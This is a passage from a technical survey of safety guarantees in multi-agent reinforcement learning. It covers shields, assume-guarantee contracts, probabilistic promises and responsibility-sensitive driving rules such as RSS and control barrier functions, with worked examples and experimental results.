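The methods differ in whether they limit losses per round or in total. All the figures below are expected losses relative to the value that the method protects:

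| Method | Most it can lose in $T$ rounds | Most it can lose in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin policy | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed $\varepsilon$-safe policy | $\varepsilon T$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Safe Policy Selection | $f(1)+\dots+f(T)$ | The current allowance, which past winnings can raise |
| Gift balance | 0 | The current balance |
| Müller and colleagues | 1 | Up to the full range of costs, once earlier gains cover it |
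| Li and Huang | $\varepsilon_{\max}T$ | $\varepsilon_{\max}$ |

### When interests are not opposed

The exploitation results mostly concern two-player zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly coincide, and each player's guaranteed maximin payoff can be far below what both could achieve.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. Each gets 0 if both swerve, and each gets −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The maximin policy is always to swerve, which guarantees at least −1. An opponent that learns this will always drive straight, and the cautious driver will get −1 every time. Ganzfried proposes a compromise that assumes the opponent plays rationally with some probability and otherwise tries to do harm. If the probability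 of harmful play is below 0.1, the driver can swerve 90% of the time. But this policy has a worst case of −1.9, so the driver gives up the maximin guarantee and relies on an assumption about the opponent.

A secured payoff also doesn't mean that a cost limit holds. Suppose the first vehicle at the junction is a heavy lorry that gets 1 for crossing alone, 0.2 for forcing its way through a conflict and 0 for waiting. Its maximin policy is to enter every time, which secures at least 0.2. If the second vehicle also learns to enter every time, every episode ends in conflict, which is ten times the limit, but the payoff guarantee still holds. Charging the lorry a fixed penalty per conflict doesn't help much, because its maximin policy switches from always entering to never entering as the penalty passes 0.2.

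*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) extends safe exploitation to general-sum games by letting the agent's worst-case payoff fall by up to a set margin. The lorry could stay within any such margin and still break the conflict limit, because that limit is not on the lorry's payoff.

To guarantee the limit, the designers have to apply the worst-case calculation to the cost itself:

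$$\max_b J_c(\pi,b)\le d.$$

For the lorry this gives $p\le0.10$ again, and the payoff it can secure drops from 0.2 to 0.02.

If the limit applies only to the average, the lorry can recover much of this loss by keeping a balance of unused risk, much like the balance of gifts. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the second vehicle enters in episode $t$ and 0 if it waits. Starting from $k_1=0$, the lorry uses

$$p_t=\min(1,\;0.10+k_t),\qquad k_{t+1}=k_t+0.10-p_t b_t.$$

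The balance $k_t$ never becomes negative, so the expected number of conflicts in the first $T$ episodes is at most $0.10\,T$, whatever the second vehicle learns. The lorry only has to see whether the second vehicle entered, even in episodes when the lorry waited. Against a constant $q=0.2$, the lorry's long-run entry rate is 0.5, the same as if it had known $q$ from the start. If $q$ rises to 0.6, the long-run rate falls to $1/6$ without any change to the rule.

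A second vehicle that learns this rule can still make a conflict certain. If it waits for nine episodes, the lorry's entry probability climbs to 1, so the second vehicle can guarantee a conflict by entering in the tenth. Repeating this gives one conflict in every ten episodes, which is exactly the average limit. A per-iterate limit doesn't let safe episodes offset an unsafe one, so the lorry has to keep its entry probability to at most 0.10 in every episode.

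## Assume-guarantee contracts that limit what each agent may do

A worst-case shield never lets the first vehicle enter the junction, even if the second vehicle has promised to wait. An assume-guarantee contract makes such promises part of the proof. Each agent's shield may rely on the other agents' promises, and in return it enforces its own agent's promises.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces the problem to two agents that each make one choice, 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. At the junction, 0 would mean waiting and 1 would mean entering. The team's reward is highest for (1,0).

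A central shield controls both agents at once and can allow all three safe pairs of actions. Agents that act separately each need a mask, which is a list of the actions that the agent may take in the present state. Two masks allow every combination of their entries, so they can't allow all three safe pairs without also allowing an unsafe one. One-sided masks keep an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Here the only such action is 0, so the masks allow only (0,0) and both vehicles wait forever.

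If agent 2 promises always to play 0, agent 1's mask can allow both actions. This makes (1,0) available again, while (1,1) remains impossible.

### Why the limit survives learning

A mask restricts which actions an agent can take, but not how often it takes each one. Suppose the two agents have masks $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the designers have checked that every pair of actions in $R_1\times R_2$ is safe. Then any two policies that give zero probability to actions outside their masks are safe together. Learning only moves probability around inside the masks, and the check doesn't depend on those probabilities. The agents therefore stay safe while both learn at once, by any algorithm, even if their policies cycle or behave chaotically.

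In Alatur and colleagues' two-agent example, there is a cost only when both agents choose action 2, so a mask that removes action 2 from one agent keeps the cost at zero in every round. The best available reward falls only from about 3.09 to 3. The loss could be much larger with other payoffs.

### Splitting a central shield

Designers can also compute a central shield first and then divide it into one mask per agent. They compute the shield by solving a safety game between the whole team and the environment. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives a procedure for dividing it. The procedure starts from one arbitrary safe joint action and tries to add actions to each agent's mask, one at a time. It accepts an action only if every new combination is safe and the agents can still tell, from what they observe, which state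 the shield is in next.

In the example above, starting from (0,0), the procedure adds 1 to agent 1's mask because (1,0) is safe. It then rejects 1 for agent 2 because that would allow (1,1). Starting from (0,1), it lets agent 2 choose either action and restricts agent 1 to 0. Either way, two of the three safe pairs remain allowed, one more than with one-sided masks. But the arbitrary starting point determines which agent may choose 1, and the team loses its best joint action if that is the wrong agent.

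Dividing a central shield among the agents rules out few additional joint actions when agents rarely compete for the same space. In Melcer and colleagues' test of collision avoidance on a grid, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state, and the divided shield allowed 22.07. Agents trained under the two shields mostly earned similar rewards, and neither group had a collision.

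| Shield | Joint actions allowed in the example | What the agents need while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Central | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | A coordinator, or messages before each action |
| One-sided masks | (0,0) | Their own masks |
| Divided central shield | (0,0) and one of the others, depending on the start | The same observation of the safety-relevant state |
| Contract in which agent 2 plays 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | Agreement on the contract, and enough information for each to work out its own mask |

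Adalat and colleagues call a shield with independent masks "factorised". *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) uses the similar term "factored" differently, for shields that each supervise a region of the state space. An agent needs approval from the shields on both sides to cross a border between regions.

### Promises and assumptions

The usual notation is $\langle A\rangle\,C\,\langle G\rangle$, read as "if assumption $A$ holds, component $C$ guarantees $G$". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a customer-service example. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

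In Adalat and colleagues' version, a contract is a list of local obligations $\langle\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n\rangle$, one per agent. Each obligation is a rule about what must hold always, at the next step, or until some event occurs. A finite run is enough to reveal any breach. Agent $i$ must keep $\varphi_i$ and may assume all the others:

$$A_i=\bigwedge_{j\ne i}\varphi_j .$$

Together, the obligations must imply the global safety requirement. In the example, "Agent 2 always plays 0" is enough, so agent 1 needs no obligation.

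However, conditional promises can hold without preventing the behaviour they were meant to prevent. Suppose each driver promises to wait if the other waits. Both promises hold if both drivers wait, but they also hold if both enter, because then neither condition is met. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a network of nine traffic lights. Each light's contract requires it to keep its queue short provided its neighbours keep theirs short. If every queue is too long, no light has broken its contract.

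### Putting the agents in order

One way to avoid circular assumptions is to number the agents and let each rely only on guarantees from agents with lower numbers. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) prove in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that this is sound. They compute each agent's shield in a version of the system without the transitions that earlier agents' guarantees rule out. If the resulting shields always leave the agents an allowed action, the whole team is safe.

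The main example is a line of ten cars in which every car must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the next. Speeds run from −10 to 20 metres a second, so cars can reverse. A collision stops both cars. A car in the middle can't guarantee its own safety, because the car behind might hit it and leave it stopped in the way of the car in front. The contract therefore starts with the rearmost car, which guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead. That car relies on this guarantee to make the same one to the next car, and so on up the line. Nobody controls the leading car, and the shields allow for anything it can physically do.

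Computing separate shields took much less time than computing a central one. With three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200-metre gap, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

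The order also helps with learning. A car's experience depends only on the cars ahead, because the car behind can't hit it. The front controlled car can therefore finish learning before the next one starts, and each car trains against the final policies of the cars that affect it. This avoids nonstationarity but requires the cars to learn one at a time. Brorholt and colleagues also trained cars with a penalty for crashes instead of a shield. The best resulting policy kept smaller gaps than the shielded cars, but with some risk of a crash.

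Such an order doesn't always exist. Suppose two robots carry a table, and each promises that its own end will stay up. Neither can make this promise first, because its end falls if the other robot lets go. It can help to rewrite the promises so that each robot promises to hold on whatever the other does, which concerns only its own actions. But Brorholt and colleagues write the promises by hand and describe finding good ones as an art.

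### Certifying all the promises together

Adalat and colleagues allow promises that depend on one another, and they check the whole contract at once. They turn each obligation into a monitor, a small automaton that enters a bad state as soon as a breach is irreversible. They then combine the environment's state with the states of all the monitors. Starting with the set $W_0$ of all combined states, they shrink it in stages, as in the worst-case safety game:

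$$W_{k+1}=\{\,x:\ \text{no promise is broken in } x,\text{ and some rectangle } R \text{ leads into } W_k \text{ for every } a\in R\,\}.$$

A rectangle $R=R_1\times\dots\times R_n$ consists of a non-empty set of actions $R_i$ for each agent $i$, and $a$ is a joint action. "Leads into $W_k$" means that every outcome with positive probability lies in $W_k$. Unlike in the worst-case game, the masks only have to work for the joint actions they allow.

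The final set is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states in which suitable masks can keep every promise indefinitely. A contract passes if its promises imply the global requirement and the initial state is in this set. For each state, the designers then choose one suitable rectangle, normally the one with the largest masks, and give each agent its part.

For the table, "up" stays in the set because both robots can hold on, which leads back to "up". If the table could slip even while both held it, the second stage would remove "up", the set would become empty and the contract would fail. The circular promises about the traffic lights can't be satisfied vacuously either, since a state where a promise is broken never enters $W_1$.

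By the soundness theorem, every possible run satisfies the global requirement if a certified contract is in force from the initial state and every agent chooses its actions from its mask. The proof is by induction over time. The first state is in the safe set, every allowed joint action leads back into that set, and no state in it has a monitor in a bad state. The proof does not depend on the agents' policies, so the guarantee holds for every trajectory, during training as well as afterwards.

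To act without messages, each agent must be able to work out its own mask from the contract and its own observations. The fixed point alone doesn't ensure this, and Adalat and colleagues state this requirement as a separate condition.

### Changing contracts during training

The safest contract to learn under may not earn the most reward, and the designers may not know in advance which agent should give way. Adalat and colleagues therefore certify a library of contracts before training. During training, a selection rule tries each contract for a block of episodes, measures the team's reward and favours the contracts that do well, giving less weight to older results because the agents are still learning.

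The safety theorem for this procedure requires that one contract govern each whole episode, that the episode start from a state the contract covers, and that switches happen only when the environment resets. At the junction, the second vehicle always waits under contract A, and the first always waits under contract B. Either contract is safe when both vehicles follow it. But if the first vehicle still follows A after the second has switched to B, each vehicle's mask contains both actions, so both vehicles may enter. Even a simultaneous switch can fail in the middle of an episode, because the current state may lie outside the new contract's safe set.

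The guarantee covers safety during the search, but Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the selection rule finds the best contract. The team can reach the best safe reward only if the library includes a contract that permits the best safe policy.

### Tests on six tasks

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants on six simulated tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. The variants included independent learners, Lagrangian methods and learners with ordinary shields. Ordinary factorised shields could enforce the requirement on three of the tasks (trains on a single track, cooperative foraging and a line of cars). On those three, teams with contracts earned higher rewards, which approached those of a shielded team under central control.

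No factorised shield exists for the requirements chosen in the other three tasks. In one of them, two robots stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The third robot must always have a route back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, its mask never lets it pass a door, because either of the other robots could step off its plate. Under the contract, the two robots must stay on their plates until the third reaches the goal.

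In another task, warehouse robots queue in a narrow space. An empty robot must get out of the way of one carrying a requested shelf, but none of its actions is safe against every move the other robot could make in the same step. The contracts that Adalat and colleagues kept for this task contained no promise stricter than the original requirement, so checking the masks jointly was enough to produce a shield. In the third task, agents lay routes across a grid, and one agent can't stop another from entering its reserved squares.

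| Task | Contracts considered | Certified safe |
|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 12,001 | 22 |
| Cooperative foraging | 4,097 | 390 |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 |
| Routes across a grid | 4,097 | 81 |
| Warehouse queue | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure plates | 2 | 1 |

These tasks were small, with two or three learning agents each. The line of cars had only two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps up to 20, whereas Brorholt and colleagues used nine controlled cars and gaps up to 200.

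### Promises kept with some probability

Masks can't express every useful promise. A traffic light can't rule out a long queue if too many cars may arrive, but it can keep the queue short with high probability. Kazemi and colleagues give a guarantee for this case. Each component learns to keep its promise against the worst behaviour of its neighbours that is still consistent with their promises. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the worst-case probabilities of success for two components, then

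$$\mathbb P(\varphi_1\text{ and }\varphi_2\text{ both hold})\ \ge\ v_1v_2 .$$

If one component changes its policy, only its own factor needs recalculating, because the other factor already covers every behaviour that keeps the promise. This is weaker than the guarantee from masks, which needs no recalculation. The components must also report their rough status to their neighbours. The traffic lights, for example, report whether fewer than 10, between 10 and 20, or more than 20 cars are waiting.

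The bound weakens as the system grows. If each light has a worst-case probability of 0.99, extending the bound to nine lights gives about 0.91, and extending it to a hundred gives 0.37. The theorem also uses exact worst-case values, whereas Kazemi and colleagues' experiments learn these values from simulation.

If designers measure each agent's average reliability instead of its worst case, they can multiply the results only if failures are independent. Otherwise, they can subtract the sum of the failure rates from 1 to get a lower bound on the agents' combined reliability. If each agent fails 1% of the time, this bound is 0.91 for nine agents but 0 for a hundred. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measures how failures depend on one another among agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, and bounds their combined reliability without assuming independence.

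*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts to divide a task among agents with different abilities. Each contract names a subtask, a time limit, a required probability of success and a rule for what happens next. Any agent that meets the contract can take over the subtask. In a maze where a rook, a king and a knight must press plates to open gates, the algorithm reassigned subtasks as it learned which piece could do them reliably.

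Klukas and Neary's method avoids the problem of simultaneous learning by running one subtask at a time while all uninvolved agents idle, and it assumes that idle agents don't interfere. The teams succeeded in every final evaluation on three benchmarks, with five training runs on each. Klukas and Neary note that their estimated success rates are not certified lower bounds. For example, a hundred successes in a hundred independent trials would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%. The contract also requires the stated success rate from the worst starting state, which random trials may miss.

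### Errors in the model and gaps in what agents see

All the deterministic guarantees depend on a correct model of each action's possible outcomes. Adalat and colleagues' construction uses only the list of these outcomes, so wrong probabilities do no harm, but a missing outcome can make a mask unsafe. Such mistakes are easy to make. Even for simple grid environments, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

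*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single model with a set of possible transition probabilities. Its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every model in the set. Designers can estimate the set from samples so that it contains the true probabilities with high probability. But if the samples include the behaviour of agents outside the contract, the set can stop containing the true probabilities as those agents learn, just as the confidence sets in single-agent proofs can.

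In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn the shield itself when the designers have neither a model nor a written safety requirement. Such a shield depends on what the agents encountered in training, so it could miss a danger that never occurred there.

Limited observation is a separate difficulty, because earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*). Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build shields for agents that see only their surroundings and can't communicate. They tested three agents moving at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, 97% of runs ended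 in a collision. There were no collisions with the less cautious of two shields, but it had no safe action to offer in 41% of runs when agents could see only one square away, and in 2% when they could see two. The more cautious shield always had a safe action to offer, but all three agents reached their targets in fewer than 1% of runs.

A robot still has to do something when its mask permits no actions. Counting only collisions would miss these failures, so an auditor should also check how often this happens and what the robot does then.

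### The size of the calculation

The agents can act without a central controller, but to certify a joint contract, the designers must build the combined system in advance. If each agent has 20 local states and a monitor with three states, $n$ agents have $60^n$ combinations, which is 216,000 for three agents and about 47 billion for six. Dividing a central shield doesn't avoid this growth. Melcer and colleagues' shield for preventing collisions on a grid had 71,130 states before they removed duplicate and unreachable ones, and a version for agents with momentum had 170,348.

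Ordered contracts scale better because each shield covers only what one agent observes. They work well for agents with a natural order, such as cars in a lane. Joint certification is more useful for small groups whose members depend on one another.

### Who enforces the promise

Contracts are more vulnerable than one-sided masks to an agent without a shield. In the two-agent example, suppose agent 1 relies on the promise and always plays 1, but agent 2 has no mask and learns to play 1 a fifth of the time. The unsafe pair then occurs in 20% of episodes. With a one-sided mask, agent 1 would always have played 0, so agent 2 could not have caused a violation whatever it learned.

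Noticing a breach may not be enough to recover from it. If a holder steps off its plate after the runner has passed the door, the runner is trapped in a place that a worst-case shield would have kept it from entering. In an ordered contract, no other agent relies on the last one, so its breach leaves the other promises intact, whereas a single breach of a joint contract can invalidate every mask. Designers can reduce this risk by treating any agent they don't trust as part of the environment, as Brorholt and colleagues do with the leading car, but this leaves the remaining agents with fewer actions to choose from.

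A promise also needs a mechanism that the learner can't override. The mask has to act between the policy and the motors or software commands, and further training must not be able to change it. A penalty in the reward is not enough. Brorholt and colleagues trained unshielded cars with a large penalty for unsafe states, and the cars still had a significant number of violations after training.

Even then, an agent that complies with its contract on paper may not be safe in practice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose recorded payment is within budget although the service may have charged additional fees. The paper therefore asks which assumptions remain, who takes responsibility for them and what happens if they fail. A monitor can help answer the last question by tracking the assumption and the guarantee separately, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM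 Agents Using Contracts* proposes. If the refund agent pays out too much, its operator can check whether the agent ignored the authorised limit or received invalid authorisation data.

One company can install masks and monitors in all its warehouse robots, but cars from different manufacturers on the same road have no common designer to do this. Each car therefore has to rely on promises from other sources, such as traffic conventions.

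## Rules that divide responsibility for avoiding harm

Drivers who have never met coordinate through conventions, such as keeping a distance and giving way. A convention works like an assume-guarantee contract that nobody negotiated, because each driver follows the rule and assumes the others do too. Ships and aircraft have universally agreed rules for avoiding collisions, as Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*. Several competing proposals exist for driverless cars, and they differ mainly in what each car may assume about the others.

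### A safe following distance

One prominent proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the company Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. For a car travelling at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\Big[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\Big]_+.$$

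Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time and $a_{\text{accel}}$ the most it may accelerate during that time. Afterwards it must brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{rear}}$. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\text{front}}$. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a_{\text{accel}}=3$, $a_{\text{rear}}=4$ and $a_{\text{front}}=8$ m/s²:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
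| $v_r\rho$ | Covered by the rear car at its present speed before it responds | 10.0 m |
| $\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2$ | Added if it is accelerating during that time | 0.4 m |
| $(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2/2a_{\text{rear}}$ | Needed by the rear car to stop from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
| $v_f^2/2a_{\text{front}}$ | Covered by the front car while it stops, so subtracted | 25.0 m |

The safe gap is therefore about 43 m. Once the gap is smaller than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction over time. When the gap first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for this response, so the rear car either restores the gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies from then on. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that no collisions occur under this rule using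 KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

The proof holds whatever the front driver learns, as long as the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 48 m. A rear car that starts 43 m behind and does only the minimum the rule requires would hit it at about 6 m/s.

Setting $a_{\text{front}}$ to infinity would cover every possible way of braking, but the gap would grow to 68 m. The worst-case shield for a vehicle in a lane is based on the same assumption, that the front vehicle could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these parameters, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

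### What a compliant car is promised

RSS has two main safety results. If the rear car follows the rule, it will never hit the front car from behind, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than $a_{\text{front}}$ or reverse. If every road user follows all the rules, there are no collisions, even at junctions and where buildings or other vehicles block the view.

At a junction, the rules give one route priority. A vehicle on that route may enter whenever the other vehicle can still stop outside the junction. If the other vehicle is already stuck in the junction, the vehicle with priority must brake if it has room to, even with a green light.

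These calculations scale well because each car works out its limits with respect to one other car at a time and then obeys the strictest, so nobody has to build the combined system that joint contracts require. The limits never contradict one another, because they only require a car to brake or to stop moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that they could conflict if the front car also had to speed up when someone approached from behind, since it might then have to accelerate for one car and brake for another.

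A compliant car has no guarantee against a collision if another driver breaks the rules. For example, a car with others on all sides can't escape a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS guarantees only that the compliant car won't be responsible, where "responsible" means having broken the rules for responding to danger. The compliant car must also take evasive action if this would prevent the crash, assuming the other driver keeps driving the same way, and wouldn't break its obligations to third parties.

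When something blocks the view, a crash can happen for which neither party is clearly responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car following it hits that vehicle. The follower isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead had kept a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't part of the collision.

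RSS gives a per-trajectory guarantee when every car follows its rules. If other cars break them, a compliant car can still exceed a limit such as $pq\le0.10$, which counts every conflict regardless of who caused it.

### Dividing the correction

The following-distance rule places most of the burden on the rear car, whereas in reciprocal collision avoidance both robots change course. Each robot calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time, and makes half of that change. If their relative velocity must change by 0.6 m/s sideways, each contributes 0.3 m/s, in opposite directions. They don't need to exchange messages, but both must use the same rule. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) explains that the original method assumes equal shares, while a later version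 chooses shares that keep each robot close to its preferred velocity.

If one robot ignores the rule, the other recalculates the correction still needed at each update and makes half of it. After five updates, it has made 97% of the original correction. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the robots are approaching each other, because the necessary correction grows as they get closer.

Control barrier functions make it possible to divide the burden unequally and still prove safety. Let $h(x)$ be a function of the joint state $x$ that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the agents have some available action for which

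$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary it may not go any further. A system that starts safe and always satisfies this inequality stays safe.

For example, two robots approach each other in a corridor and must stay at least 1 m apart. Their speeds towards each other are $u_1$ and $u_2$, and neither can exceed 1.5 m/s. If $h$ is the distance between them minus 1 m, then $dh/dt=-(u_1+u_2)$. With $\alpha(h)=h$ per second, the condition is

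$$u_1+u_2\le h.$$

When two robots are 3 m apart, a coupled constraint limits their combined speed to 2 m/s. A robot that makes no assumption about the other must allow for it moving at 1.5 m/s, so it can move at only 0.5 m/s itself. It has to start backing away once they are less than 2.5 m apart.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, divide the constraint by addition. In the corridor, their rule becomes

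$$u_i\le\frac h2-\gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_1+\gamma_2\ge0.$$

A positive $\gamma_i$ gives robot $i$ more responsibility. When $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are both zero, each robot may move at up to 1 m/s when they are 3 m apart. With $\gamma_1=0.5$ and $\gamma_2=-0.5$, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. The two limits add up to the joint constraint, so the robots stay safe whatever they learn, as long as each stays within its share. The theorem requires every agent to comply. If robot 2 keeps moving at 1.5 m/s while robot 1 uses its full even share, they come closer than 1 m after about a second.

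Leung and colleagues instead express responsibility as unequal limits on the vehicles' controls in a worst-case calculation. In their motorway example, the merging car has a lower top speed but full use of its steering, brakes and accelerator. They assume that the car already in the lane will steer and change speed only within narrower limits.

### Learning the shares from human drivers

Traffic law doesn't give a value of $\gamma$ for every situation, so three papers estimate the shares from human driving. Cosner and colleagues used recordings from the Boston Seaport in the nuScenes dataset. They trained a neural network to find the strictest shares that the recorded drivers still mostly satisfied, given a map-like image of each scene and the relative positions and speeds of two vehicles. Without this preference for strictness, they couldn't have told from the data whether a driver slowed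 down to be safe or wanted to slow down anyway.

The network learned that a car behind bears more responsibility than the car in front, and that a stopped car must not interfere with one already crossing a junction. Cosner and colleagues then ran 120 ten-second simulations. They added 1 m/s² to the controlled car's intended acceleration to make it irresponsible, and used one of three constraints to correct it:

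| Measure | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |
| Violations of the constraint by recorded drivers | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

The learned shares combined the low violation rate of the worst-case constraint with almost the same progress as the even split. But if the percentages are fractions of runs, the learned shares had one violation and the even split had three, which is too few to show that learned shares are safer. The last row matters more for the guarantee, because recorded drivers broke the learned constraint 9.5% of the time. The theorem's condition that everyone complies therefore failed even before anyone adapted.

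Remy and colleagues (2024) define responsibility as willingness to give up one's preferred action. Their model finds the joint action that minimises

$$\sum_i\gamma_i\,\lVert u_i-u_i^{\text{des}}\rVert^2$$

subject to the joint safety constraint, where $u_i^{\text{des}}$ is what agent $i$ would do if it were alone. The $\gamma_i$ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and here a *lower* value means more responsibility. If both corridor robots want to move at 1.5 m/s but their combined speed may be only 2 m/s, they must slow down by 1 m/s in total. Ignoring small correction terms in the full model, $\gamma_1=0.2$ means that robot 1 slows by 0.8 m/s and robot 2 by 0.2 m/s.

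The data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When the cars started side by side at equal speed, either might go first, and the model gave both drivers equal responsibility in every situation. In the full dataset, a faster car starting behind usually overtook, and the model reproduced this bias by learning that the faster car was less responsible. Remy and colleagues present the model as a way to analyse behaviour. It doesn't guarantee safety, because it allows violations of the safety constraint at a penalty.

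*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, April 2026) addresses the problem of mixed behaviour with a model that produces a probability distribution over shares of responsibility, so it can represent a situation in which either driver might yield. The study used five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection in the INTERACTION dataset, with up to six vehicles at a time and up to three seconds of history. In one scene, the model at first allowed for a newly arriving car either speeding up or slowing down, then gave the car more responsibility as it neared the intersection, which another car had reached first.

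Nobody can observe the true shares, so the paper tests them indirectly by predicting where the cars will be over the next second. The five versions of the model had average errors of 0.18 to 0.22 m, compared with 0.41 m for assuming that every driver did what they preferred. A network that predicted the drivers' actions directly, without shares, had an error of 0.14 m. Most cars in the recordings kept a nearly constant speed, and two of the five versions gave everyone the same share in every scene.

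Both models also depend on a guess about what each driver wanted, because recorded speeds alone don't show how much each driver gave up. For the intersection, the guess was that everyone wanted to reach 10 m/s. Suppose the corridor robots are each recorded moving at 1 m/s. If both wanted 1.5 m/s, they shared the correction equally. If robot 1 wanted only 1 m/s, robot 2 made the entire correction.

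### When others adapt to the division

None of these experiments tested whether other road users would adapt to a car that used the learned shares, so we have to infer the likely effects of learning from how the rules work.

A share of responsibility fitted to past behaviour can become wrong once a car starts using it, as can a safety radius calibrated on recorded pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one driving policy may fail for another, because the new policy may include a rare action that confuses human drivers.

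Suppose the corridor robots start with an even split, and robot 2 then learns that robot 1 always slows down. At a distance of 3 m, robot 2 raises its speed from 1 to 1.3 m/s, which breaks the joint limit of 2 m/s. If robot 1 refits the shares to the new data, it slows to 0.7 m/s. Robot 2 can then try 1.5 m/s, and after another refit robot 1 slows to 0.5 m/s, its worst-case speed. Each refit restores safety only after a violation, and by the end robot 1 is making the whole correction.

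A learner can also benefit directly from others' caution, as a reckless driver does against a cautious one in Chicken. Under RSS, a car that cuts in too closely breaks the rules, but the car behind must still avoid the crash if it can. If the learner's reward penalises only crashes, every successful evasion by another car reinforces cutting in. For example, if the learner gets a reward of 1 for the time it saves by forcing its way in and −500 for a crash, cutting in raises its expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below about 0.2%. The better the compliant cars are at evasion, the more often this condition holds.

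The shares of responsibility that Remy and colleagues learned from lane swaps could create a similar incentive. If automated cars yield to faster cars behind them because past drivers did, other drivers have a reason to approach faster.

Designers can remove part of this incentive by penalising a breach whether or not a crash follows. RSS makes this practical because its rules depend on positions, speeds and accelerations, which other cars can measure. Designers can also build the limits into a shield for cars they control, but other manufacturers' cars and human drivers would need outside enforcement.

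### IEEE 2846

In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2022) published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for the safety models used in automated vehicles. For a set of driving scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build these models. It doesn't prescribe RSS or any other model. It also doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE's working group states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

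The standard is active. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) said the approved draft of the amendment was on sale and the formal version would follow in the summer. The working group also planned a workshop for 30 July 2026 to consider new projects.

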